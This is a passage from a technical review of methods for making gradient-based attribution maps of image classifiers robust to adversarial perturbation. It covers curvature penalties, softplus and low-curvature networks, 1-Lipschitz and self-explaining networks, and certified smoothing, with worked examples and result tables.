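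With a black baseline and pixels between 0 and 1, the IG map changes by at most (K_grad/2 + K_out)·‖d‖₂ if both constants hold along the paths from the baseline. The K_grad term comes from changes in the average gradient along the path, and the K_out term comes from changes in the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

A function of two variables shows the difference between steepness and curvature:

f = x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 5x₁² + 5x₂².

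The function's gradient is (1 − 10x₁, 0.8 + 10x₂), and its Hessian has eigenvalues −10 and 10. The table compares this function with the same function after the coefficients of its squared terms shrink to −1 and +1.

| | Coefficients −5 and +5 | Coefficients −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (0, 0) | (1.0, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.8) |
| Gradient at (0.02, 0.02) | (0.8, 1.0) | (0.96, 0.84) |
| Change in f | 0.036 | 0.036 |
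| K_grad | 10 | 2 |
| K_out within 0.0283 of (0, 0) | 1.56 | 1.34 |

With the larger coefficients, the step to (0.02, 0.02), of length 0.0283, reverses the ranking of the two features although f barely changes, while the ranking holds with the smaller ones. Along this diagonal, the ranking flips just beyond (0.01, 0.01) with the larger coefficients and just beyond (0.05, 0.05) with the smaller ones, so cutting the curvature to a fifth makes the distance over which the ranking holds five times as long. K_out differs by only about 17% between the two functions, so it barely reflects this difference.

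A theorem in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* appears to contradict this distinction by stating that the robustness of the gradient map is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the output. But the proof only shows that K_grad is at most 2K_out/‖x − x*‖, where x* is the neighbour at which the map changes fastest. Since x* can lie arbitrarily close to x, this bound can be arbitrarily large. The paper's training method uses the eigenvalue relation instead, so it doesn't depend on the theorem.

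### Smooth Surface Regularization

*Smoothed Geometry*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, measures robustness by the same local Lipschitz constant as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, and calls a method globally robust if one constant holds for all inputs. To lower this constant for gradient maps, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) adds the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian to the training loss:

L(x) + c · ξmax(H̃),

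where c is the weight of the penalty.

For a ReLU network the Hessian of a class score is zero almost everywhere, so SSR uses the Hessian of the loss. Inside one linear region of the network, the class scores are Wᵀx + b, and each column of W is the gradient of one score. The loss still curves there, because the softmax that turns scores into probabilities p is not linear. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice gives a formula that the paper takes from Singla and colleagues:

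H̃ = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

For a CIFAR-10 image, H̃ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, but with ten classes, a 10 × 10 matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues. The algorithm obtains this smaller matrix by factoring the middle term of H̃ as MMᵀ, setting B = WM, and computing BᵀB instead of BBᵀ.

The formula leaves out the jumps of the gradient at the borders between linear regions, because it treats W as constant. In a ReLU network these jumps are the only way in which the gradient of a class score can change, so SSR doesn't penalise them directly. The case of two classes shows what it penalises instead. The largest eigenvalue is then

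ξmax = p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖²,

where p is the probability of one class and w₁ and w₂ are the gradients of the two scores. Training can lower this value by shortening the difference between the gradients. It can also lower it by making the network more confident: raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 divides the penalty by 25 even if W stays the same. In this case SSR is a penalty on the size of a gradient, weighted by the network's uncertainty.

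The experiment used 500 CIFAR-10 images, attacked with budgets ε of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The paper reports the area under the curve of each measure against log₂ ε. The table shows these areas divided by 3, the width of the log₂ ε interval, to give an average over the budgets. The figures are for input-gradient maps multiplied by the input, under a top-k attack on a ResNet-20.

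| Training | Cosine distance | Spearman correlation | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.23 | 0.62 | not given | not given |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.74 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.67 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.92 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR was more robust than natural training and slightly more robust than adversarial training, but far less robust than IG-NORM, which was much less accurate. In the paper, tripling the SSR weight reduced training accuracy after 25 epochs from 81% to 62% and did not reliably improve robustness.

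In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer objected that SSR was far weaker than IG-NORM without being much faster. Others criticised the lack of any measure of variability and the use of a single setting for each baseline. The single setting is a serious problem for the comparison with adversarial training. According to the supplementary material, pixels ran from 0 to 255 and the adversarial budget was a Euclidean length of 0.25. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 2, the smallest budget in the test, has a Euclidean length of 111. If both settings applied to the same run, adversarial training used perturbations more than 400 times shorter than those in the test.

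In the supplementary material, adversarial training also gave much better results when pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 that others had adversarially trained with ε = 8 reached an average cosine distance of 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a naturally trained one. So the experiments show that SSR improves on natural training, but not that it matches adversarial training with a sensible perturbation size.

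### Uniform Gradient and attacks that transfer

For users who can't retrain a network, *Smoothed Geometry* proposes Uniform Gradient. It averages the input gradient over points z drawn uniformly from the neighbourhood of radius r around x:

UG(x) = E[∇f(z)].

With a single input variable, the average is simply

UG(x) = [f(x + r) − f(x − r)] / 2r.

Moving x by d changes each of the two outputs by at most K_out·|d|, so UG changes by at most K_out·|d|/r. Bounding the output's Lipschitz constant is enough here because averaging has replaced the gradient with a difference between outputs. For 0.001·sin(1000x) and r = 0.1, the attribution's Lipschitz constant drops from 1,000 to at most 10.

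On ImageNet, Uniform Gradient did better than SmoothGrad, which averages over Gaussian noise, but it did worse on CIFAR-10 and Flower. The paper suggests that the number of input dimensions may play a role, but the noise levels offer a simpler explanation. On CIFAR-10 and Flower, which have small images, Uniform Gradient used a radius of 4 out of 255, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2.3. SmoothGrad's standard deviation was a tenth of the pixel range, or roughly ten times as large. On ImageNet, both methods used much wider noise.

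The paper also examines whether an attack on one kind of map damages the others. If it does, an attacker could save computation by attacking the input gradient instead of IG or SmoothGrad, which took 50 gradients per map in these experiments. The paper's analysis suggests that attacks transfer less easily when the network's decision surface is smooth. To test this, it perturbed 200 ImageNet pictures to move the centre of mass of the input-gradient map, then measured how much the other maps changed. The table compares these results with those of top-k attacks aimed at each method, again averaged over the four budgets.

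| Map | Cosine distance, attack on this map | Cosine distance, attack on the input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| IG | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The attack on the input gradient changed IG more than the two smoothed maps, which the paper cites as support for its claim. But all four maps came from the same naturally trained ResNet-50, so the experiment compares explanation methods and can't show what a smoother network would do. The two columns are also nearly identical, which suggests that the perturbations transferred almost completely, although the attacks had different objectives and the direct ones covered 1,000 pictures. SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient changed less because they are less sensitive to any perturbation, including one designed for them.

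### Penalising the whole Hessian

After Dombrowski and colleagues had identified high curvature as a cause of manipulable explanations in 2019, they left changes to the training process for future work. A year later, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the objective

L(x) + ζ‖H‖²,

where H is the Hessian of the winning class's score, ‖H‖ its Frobenius norm and ζ the weight of the penalty. The squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It is therefore never smaller than |λ|max², and the penalty acts on curvature in all directions, whereas SSR targets only the largest eigenvalue.

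Computing H in full would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its norm from random vectors.

1. Draw a vector v whose entries are independent standard normal numbers.
2. Compute the input gradient and its product with v, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the input. The result is Hv.
4. Use the squared length of Hv as the estimate of ‖H‖².

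The estimate is correct on average because the products vᵢvⱼ of different entries average to zero and the squares vᵢ² average to one. For the function with coefficients −5 and +5, Hv is (−10v₁, 10v₂). Its squared length is 100(v₁² + v₂²), which averages 200, the sum of the squared entries of H, (−10)² + 10². In the reported measurements, a single draw had a relative error of 6%, and averaging over a batch of images reduced it further. The penalty requires a network with a smooth activation such as softplus.

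The paper's other proposal for the training process is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. For a fully connected softplus network with n layers, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · Σₘ (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖Wₙ‖), for m from 1 to n,

where ‖Wₗ‖ is the Frobenius norm of the weights in layer l. With one layer, the bound is (β/4)‖W‖². Halving the weights then quarters the bound on the Hessian but only halves the corresponding bound on the gradient, so the possible change shrinks relative to the map as well as in absolute terms.

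The argument also extends to ReLU networks, where the product of the layers' squared norms limits how much the gradient can change at each kink on the path from the original image x to the perturbed image. Weight decay reduces that limit but not necessarily the number of kinks. The bound assumes that the output stays constant along the path.

The group trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the ingredients to see what each one adds. They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and computed the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps before and after. The results below use noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. Where softplus is used, β = 10.

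| Weight decay | Activation | ζ | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 0 | 86.10% | 0.62 |
| 0 | Softplus | 0 | 85.61% | 0.34 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus | 0 | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| 0 | Softplus | 10⁻⁶ | 85.74% | 0.73 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus | 10⁻⁶ | 88.24% | 0.73 |

Weight decay, which many networks already use and which adds almost no computation, nearly doubled the correlation on its own, from 0.32 to 0.62, without lowering accuracy below its starting point. The Hessian penalty raised the correlation further, to 0.73. In these rows, adding weight decay to the Hessian penalty raised accuracy by 2.5 points but made the maps no more stable, although Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that combining the methods brings the most benefit. The extra accuracy leaves room for a stronger penalty. With β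 = 5 and ζ = 10⁻⁴, the correlation reached 0.88 at an accuracy of 86.35%, still above that of the original network.

Combining all the measures also raised the correlation for other attribution methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for IG and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance scores backwards through the network and was already stable.

All of these tests used random noise, which is much easier to withstand than an attack. To first order, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes the gradient by an average squared amount of σ²‖H‖², where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian. Up to a constant, the Hessian penalty minimises this same quantity. An attacker, however, would choose the worst direction. Suppose a Hessian in 3,072 dimensions has one eigenvalue of 50 and the rest are zero. A random step of length 1 typically moves the gradient by about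 0.9, while a step of the same length along the eigenvector moves it by 50. A small Frobenius norm also limits this worst case, but only at the points where the norm is small. Training measures it at the training images, and the curvature could be higher a short distance away.

### Penalising the size of the gradient

The oldest penalty in this family, Drucker and LeCun's double backpropagation, penalises the squared length of the loss gradient and involves no Hessian. Drucker and LeCun wanted to improve generalisation. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained networks with the same penalty, partly to make their raw gradients smooth. They argued that methods such as SmoothGrad may hide a network's real sensitivity to background pixels, and that the need to smooth a map may point to a problem with the network.

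The experiments mainly tested the networks' predictions. On MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letter images, the regularised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, generally better than adversarially trained networks did when the perturbations were large. The gradient maps also looked smoother and more sensible, but the paper makes no quantitative claim about them and does not measure whether they were stable under attack.

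A small gradient can still be unstable. Multiplying the example function with coefficients −5 and +5 by 0.1 cuts the penalty, the squared length of the gradient at (0, 0), a hundredfold, from 1.64 to 0.0164. The step to (0.02, 0.02) still reverses the ranking, as the gradient changes from (0.10, 0.08) to (0.08, 0.10). Conversely, the linear function 100x₁ + 80x₂ has a very long gradient that never changes. *Smoothed Geometry* argues that penalising the longest gradient in a neighbourhood makes gradient maps robust, because two gradients there can't differ by more than twice that length. This limits the absolute change in the gradient, but not the change relative to its length.

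The penalty can still stabilise the direction of the map. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* tested it in 2026 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The paper calls the method explicit curvature regularisation, although its formula contains only the input gradient. The attack maximised the distance between the original and attacked maps, with a deduction for changes in the output. Both maps were first scaled to length 1, so shrinking the gradient alone could not improve the result. For a ResNet-50, the average distance fell from 0.61 to 0.11, and accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. For a vision transformer, whose maps were already much more stable without the penalty, the distance fell from 0.11 to 0.08. Keeping gradients small at many training images may limit how sharply the network's output can bend between them, but the experiment doesn't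 isolate the cause.

### The cost of second derivatives

A penalty on the input gradient, like the penalties on IG, requires second derivatives in every weight update and makes the computation graph much larger. The Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues adds another round of differentiation. SSR avoids this extra round because the formula for H̃ contains only probabilities and first derivatives.

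Ross and Doshi-Velez report that their penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training roughly tripled it. They also found signs that regularised networks take longer to converge. Some software, they noted, did not support second derivatives for every operation. In the 2026 comparison, the same kind of penalty made training about four times slower. That paper argues that a large learning rate can lower the input curvature as a side effect of ordinary training, without computing second derivatives.

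## Which changes to the network's architecture help?

A network's components limit how sharply its gradient can change, so choosing smoother components can make attribution maps more stable. The simplest change is to replace ReLU with softplus, which can lower the curvature considerably without reducing accuracy. Three other, more complex designs also improved stability in their developers' experiments, but none of those experiments used the attribution attacks described earlier, and other researchers have broken one of the designs.

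### Softplus in place of ReLU

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed softplus as a defence in 2019, although attackers also use it to find perturbations. Their argument starts from the surface that all images with the same class score form in the input space. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attack that leaves the score unchanged moves the image along the surface, so it can turn the gradient quickly only where the surface bends sharply. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet in kinks, which softplus rounds off.

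Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby images p and q with the same score, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ βC · d(p, q),

where d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route between the images along the surface. C depends on the weights and grows as the gradient gets shorter. The factor β comes from the second derivative of softplus. The route along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between p and q, so even two almost identical images may have very different maps.

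Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each neuron by the slope of the activation function. A smaller β makes this slope change more gradually as the neuron's input changes. If the input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope changes by almost 1 with β = 100, by 0.46 with β = 10 and by 0.05 with β = 1.

In the 2019 version of the defence, the trained ReLU network still makes the predictions, but the map comes from a copy that replaces ReLU with softplus, with a β of about 1. Lowering β in this copy restored the original maps of images that an attacker had manipulated to change the ReLU network's maps. An attacker who knows about the defence can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with β = 0.8, and for all six explanation methods the manipulated maps resembled the attacker's target maps less closely than they did without smoothing. However, most of these attacks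 ran for 200 to 500 steps, while most attacks on the unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500, so a longer attack might have done better.

SmoothGrad gave about the same protection, but it needs a forward and a backward pass for each of 10 to 50 noisy versions of the image, whereas the softplus copy of the network needs only one of each. For a one-layer network, the two methods give exactly the same map if SmoothGrad draws its noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution.

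Swapping the activation after training has a drawback, because the map then explains a network that doesn't make the predictions. With β = 1, softplus outputs 0.69 where ReLU outputs 0, and the later layers never learned to handle such values. Training with softplus from the start removes the mismatch, but it lets the weights adapt, which could undo the smoothing. For any positive number k,

softplus_β(kz) = k · softplus_kβ(z).

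If training multiplied one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divided the next layer's weights by 10, the network would behave as if β in the first of those layers were ten times larger. Dombrowski and colleagues checked whether this happened in 2020 and found that the weights stayed about the same size for different values of β, while the Hessian norm fell. β must still be small enough to help, since β = 10 alone hardly helped in their noise test.

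### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, rule out this kind of rescaling by controlling the weights as well as β. They measure curvature relative to the gradient:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖.

Here f is the classification loss and ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of its Hessian. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Doubling f doubles both norms, so C stays the same. If f is roughly quadratic around x, a step of length 0.01 changes the gradient by at most 0.01·C(x) times the gradient's length.

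Calculating C during training would require the Hessian, so Srinivas and colleagues split the curvature across the layers. For two functions of one variable, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)), the chain rule gives

f″/f′ = f₁″/f₁′ + f₁′ · (f₂″/f₂′).

The relative curvature of two layers together is the first layer's relative curvature plus the second's multiplied by the first layer's slope. If both layers have a relative curvature of 2 and the first has a slope of 5, the total is 2 + 5 × 2 = 12. With a slope of 1, the total is 4. The theorem for networks with many layers and inputs has the same structure, with an extra factor for the width of each layer. A low-curvature network therefore needs activations that bend little and linear layers that don't amplify their input.

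For softplus the relative curvature is at most β, but a very small β makes the outputs large in deep networks. Softplus at 0 equals (log 2)/β, and applying it n times gives log(n + 1)/β. With β = 0.1, this is about 7 after one layer and 24 after ten. Srinivas and colleagues therefore subtract (log 2)/β, so that the output at 0 is always 0. This centered softplus approaches the line x/2 as β shrinks and ReLU as β grows. The network learns a separate β for each layer.

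In the convolutional and fully connected layers, spectral normalisation divides the weights by the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. Batch normalisation also needs a limit, because it divides each channel by its standard deviation and can therefore amplify weak signals. Limiting its amplification to 1 tended to make training diverge or fail, so each layer instead learns its own maximum, γ.

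Training still needs a penalty to keep these values small:

λ_β · (sum of all β) + λ_γ · (sum of all log γ).

This penalty takes little compute because it involves only a few parameters and no second derivatives. It differs from the theorem's bound, which multiplies the layers' amplification factors and would grow exponentially with depth.

The table shows averages over two runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The standard network uses softplus with β = 1,000 to approximate ReLU, and the gradient penalty penalizes the length of the loss gradient.

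| Training | Gradient length | Relative curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 500 |

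The low-curvature network reduced the relative curvature to about a quarter and lost almost no accuracy. But the older combination of softplus and weight decay, which Srinivas and colleagues included as a baseline, did just as well in less time. All the networks used weight decay, so the lower β in softplus probably explains most of the baseline's gain. The low-curvature network's new components therefore add little by themselves, although combining them with the gradient penalty gave by far the lowest curvature.

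Srinivas and colleagues tested the stability of the loss gradient by adding random noise with a Euclidean length between 0.001 and 0.1. Relative to its length, the gradient changed about ten times less in the combined network than in the standard one. The average curvatures suggest a similar ratio. For a step of 0.01, the quadratic approximation limits the relative change to about 2.7 for the standard network and 0.25 for the combined one.

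These perturbations are much smaller than those in attribution attacks. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, more than 17 times the largest noise in the test. Under the approximation, a perturbation that long could change the gradient by up to 44 times its own length even in the combined network, so the approximation offers no protection against such attacks.

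Low curvature alone did little to protect the predictions from attack. Under a PGD attack of length 0.1, accuracy was 37.6% for the standard network and 39.7% for the low-curvature network. Adding the gradient penalty to the low-curvature network raised accuracy to 63.4%, close to the 64.7% from adversarial training. The method also doesn't cover self-attention, so a transformer would need a different change, such as attention without softmax.

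### 1-Lipschitz networks

A 1-Lipschitz network is one whose score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) builds such networks from layers that each satisfy this limit. An iterative algorithm pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, which preserve a vector's length. The activation function, GroupSort2, only sorts its inputs in pairs, so it doesn't lengthen vectors either.

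This design limits the length of the gradient but not how fast it turns, since a network with GroupSort2 is piecewise linear, like one with ReLU. Serrurier and colleagues attribute the quality of their saliency maps to the constraint in combination with a special loss. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is

(average score of class −1) − (average score of class +1) + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x)).

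The last term penalises images on the wrong side of the decision boundary or within a margin m of it. The rest of the loss falls as the gap between the average scores of the two classes grows. An unconstrained network could widen this gap without limit by scaling up its output. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the scores of two images can differ by at most the distance between the images. The largest possible gap therefore equals the smallest average distance that the images of one class must move to reproduce the other class. The way of moving them that achieves this minimum is called an optimal transport plan, and it pairs each image with a destination in the other class.

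Suppose the plan pairs an image x with an image z at distance 5. If the network maximises the gap, its score must drop by exactly 5 from x to z. The score can't fall faster than 1 per unit of distance, so it must fall at this rate all the way. The gradient therefore points along the line between x and z. Serrurier and colleagues prove that this also holds when the loss includes the margin term. If the classes don't overlap and m is small enough, the gradient also points along the shortest route to the decision boundary, and |f(x)| is the length of that route. The saliency map then shows which pixels would have to change to flip the class.

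These results hold for a network that minimises the loss perfectly, and even then they don't guarantee stable attribution maps. An image halfway between two parts of the decision boundary has two shortest paths to the boundary, and a tiny shift in the image can switch the gradient from the direction of one path to that of the other.

The maps were nevertheless more stable in the experiments. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the saliency maps of nearby inputs. The published figures measure dissimilarity, so each value here is 1 minus the published one. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is "moustache".

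| Dataset | Unconstrained network | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Cat vs Dog | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The correlation rose on every dataset but never reached 0.5, so the pixel ranking still changed considerably. The comparison can't show how much the loss contributed, because the unconstrained networks also had different activations and no constraint on their layers.

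Serrurier and colleagues claim that SmoothGrad is unnecessary for a 1-Lipschitz network because it gives nearly the same map as the plain gradient. This is doubtful on ImageNet. The distance between the two maps was almost the same for the 1-Lipschitz network (3.7 × 10⁻⁸) as for the unconstrained one (4.3 × 10⁻⁸). On a measure of how well attribution scores predict the effect of replacing pixels with noise, the 1-Lipschitz network's plain gradient scored 0.240 and its SmoothGrad map 0.001, so the two maps can't be interchangeable.

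The constraint also lowered accuracy from 98% to 96% on Cat vs Dog and from 75% to 67% on ImageNet, where a network with twice as many parameters recovered 3 points. Training took three to six times longer, but predictions took about as long as before.

### Self-explaining networks

Networks can also produce their own explanations as part of the prediction. In the self-explaining neural network that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, the score is a sum

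f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x).

Each h is a concept, a number that measures how strongly a feature, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, is present. Each θ is a relevance score, which acts like a coefficient in a linear model but can differ from input to input. One network computes the concepts and another computes the relevance scores. The concepts must be few, and a decoder must be able to reconstruct the image from them. The user sees each concept as the few training images that activate it most. If the concepts are the raw inputs, the relevance scores form an ordinary attribution map.

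This architecture alone doesn't make the explanation stable or even correct, because a deep network can produce any relevance scores it likes. For example, f(x) = x² fits the formula with θ(x) = x and h(x) = x. At x = 3 the relevance score is 3, but the slope of the function is 6. Self-explaining networks therefore also need a training penalty:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖,

where J contains the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. In the example the penalty is 6 − 3 = 3. By the product rule, the general expression equals the length of the vector

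h₁∇θ₁ + … + hₖ∇θₖ,

which is zero if the relevance scores are constant around x. The network then acts locally like a linear model of its concepts. But the vector can also be zero because changes in the relevance scores cancel, the same blind spot that adversarial training has for attributions.

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used their local Lipschitz estimate again. For self-explaining networks, they divided by the change in the concepts instead of the change in the input, so the ratio to maximise is

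‖θ(x) − θ(x̃)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x̃)‖.

On MNIST and several tabular datasets, the self-explaining networks were much more stable than all the other methods, including IG and also LIME and SHAP, which query the model on altered inputs. The search should have favoured the other methods, because it was more thorough for the self-explaining networks, where it could follow gradients, than for the others, where it was limited to 40 or 200 black-box evaluations. On MNIST, however, the denominators differ, so the ratios aren't directly comparable.

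The penalty hardly reduced accuracy. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one, and on some tabular data a moderate penalty raised it. A self-explaining network reached 78.56% on CIFAR-10. The stability comparison did not include larger photographs.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the concepts instead of the relevance scores. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST and changed each pixel by up to 0.3. In one example, the attack made the concepts for a 9 close to those for a 2, but the network still classified the image as a 9 and the relevance scores hardly changed. Across the test set, the attack usually brought an image's concepts closer to those of an image from another class than they had originally been to those of any other image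 from its own class.

The stability measure can't detect this attack. It divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so the more the concepts change, the more stable the explanation appears. Zheng and colleagues also attacked PrototypeDL, a network that compares each image with learned example digits. Its coefficients are fixed after training, so its ratio is always zero. But after a small perturbation to a handwritten 2, the closest example was a 0, while the network still predicted a 2.

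Zheng and colleagues suggest training the concept network adversarially or adding a Lipschitz penalty to it. The weakness doesn't affect versions that use the raw inputs as concepts, because an attacker can change those inputs by at most ε.

### How close these designs come to a Lipschitz guarantee

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, proposes Lipschitz stability of the attribution map as the mathematical remedy for manipulated explanations. According to the survey, SmoothGrad approximates this property, and methods that average integrated gradients over many baselines enforce it in expectation.

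An architecture can guarantee that the gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant may be too large to be useful. The gradient of a ReLU or GroupSort2 network jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant. A softplus network's gradient does have one. For a fully connected softplus network with five layers, β = 1 and weights of Frobenius norm 3 in each layer, Dombrowski and colleagues' bound on the Hessian is about 22,000. The gradient of this network can't be longer than 3⁵ = 243, so two gradients never differ by more than 486. The Lipschitz bound therefore adds information only for inputs less than 0.022 apart.

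Low-curvature networks come closest to a useful guarantee, since they limit both the activations and the amplification between them. But their theorem contains the width of every layer as a factor, and the low curvatures in the table are measured averages, so an attacker may find an image and direction with higher curvature. The 1-Lipschitz networks have an exact and useful constant, but it applies to the score, so it protects the prediction rather than the attribution. The definition of self-explaining networks includes a local version of the property, measured against the concepts, but training only encourages it.

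## Can robustness be added after training, and can it be guaranteed?

A user who can't retrain a network can still compute its attribution maps differently, usually by averaging several maps. In a test where the attacker knew about the averaging, averaging made a naturally trained network somewhat more robust, but not enough to replace robust training. Averaging also makes mathematical guarantees possible. Most of them cover a smoothed or thresholded map instead of the original one, and hold only for perturbations much smaller than those used in attribution attacks. There are also guarantees for the original gradient map, but the most general ones work best for networks trained to satisfy them.

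### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017 to make gradient maps look less noisy, averages the input gradient g over noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = E[g(x + η)], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Each input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

The noisy copies of an image x and those of its neighbour x + δ come from two overlapping clouds of points. Where the clouds overlap, the same gradients contribute to both averages, so only the remaining points can make the averages differ. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* turns this into an exact limit. Suppose each attribution score lies between 0 and 1, and let h̄(x) be the average of one score over the noisy copies. Then

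|Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / σ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if the average score is 0.5 and the perturbation is half as long as σ, the transformed score starts at 0 and stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The average score itself therefore stays between 0.31 and 0.69. The limit requires nothing of the network, which may have kinks or even jumps.

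The drawback of this stability is that the map now describes the network's behaviour over a wide region. An ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.2 has a Euclidean length of about 78, whereas changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. The limit also applies to each score separately, so two pixels with nearly equal averages can still swap ranks.

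In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) measured how much smoothing helps against an attacker who knows about it. They averaged maps over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around the image, then attacked the averaged map with a Euclidean version of the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the unsmoothed map's result first in each cell and the smoothed map's second.

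| Training | Gradient, top-k intersection | IG, top-k intersection | IG, Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 34.49% → 38.53% | 47.42% → 53.02% | 0.1744 → 0.3819 |
| IG-NORM | 65.75% → 62.61% | 70.75% → 67.30% | 0.5098 → 0.4494 |
| TRADES | 64.50% → 60.82% | 68.21% → 65.28% | 0.5030 → 0.4533 |
| IGR | 83.54% → 83.63% | 84.02% → 84.60% | 0.7839 → 0.7612 |

Smoothing made the naturally trained network's maps more robust, especially on tau, but made those of the IG-NORM and TRADES networks less robust. The naturally trained network's smoothed maps were still much less robust than the others' unsmoothed maps. Stronger noise might have helped more, because the noise used was light. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions shifts a typical colour value by only about 0.009.

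Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing lowers sensitivity. Wang and Kong attribute their disagreement with this finding to the choice of measure. Yeh and colleagues used the Euclidean distance between maps, which averaging can reduce just by making the maps smaller in magnitude.

### Averaging over methods and projecting onto the data

Laura Rieger and Lars Kai Hansen proposed in 2020 to average the maps of several attribution methods instead of the maps of several noisy copies. If an attack changes the map of only one method out of five, and all maps have the same scale, the average changes only a fifth as much as that map. They report that the combined map resists manipulation even when the attacker knows the network's weights and the methods in the average.

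How well averaging attribution methods protects against an attack depends on how far an attack on one method carries over to the others. In the ImageNet experiment in *Smoothed Geometry*, perturbations aimed at the input gradient changed integrated gradients (IG) and two smoothed gradient maps about as much as direct attacks on them did. Averaging such closely related methods should therefore help less than averaging methods that work differently.

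Also in 2020, Christopher Anders and colleagues considered a different attacker, who modifies the model instead of the input. The attacker might want the model to keep making discriminatory predictions while its explanations point to harmless features. This is possible because real data usually occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, and the model's behaviour away from that surface affects its gradients but not its predictions on the data.

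Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, use a simple case in a proof. Suppose a feature x₂ is zero for every example in the data. The models f = x₁ and f′ = x₁ + 10x₂ then make identical predictions on the data, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 10). The explanation of f′ gives x₂ ten times the importance of x₁. No test based only on inputs, labels and predictions from this data can distinguish the two models.

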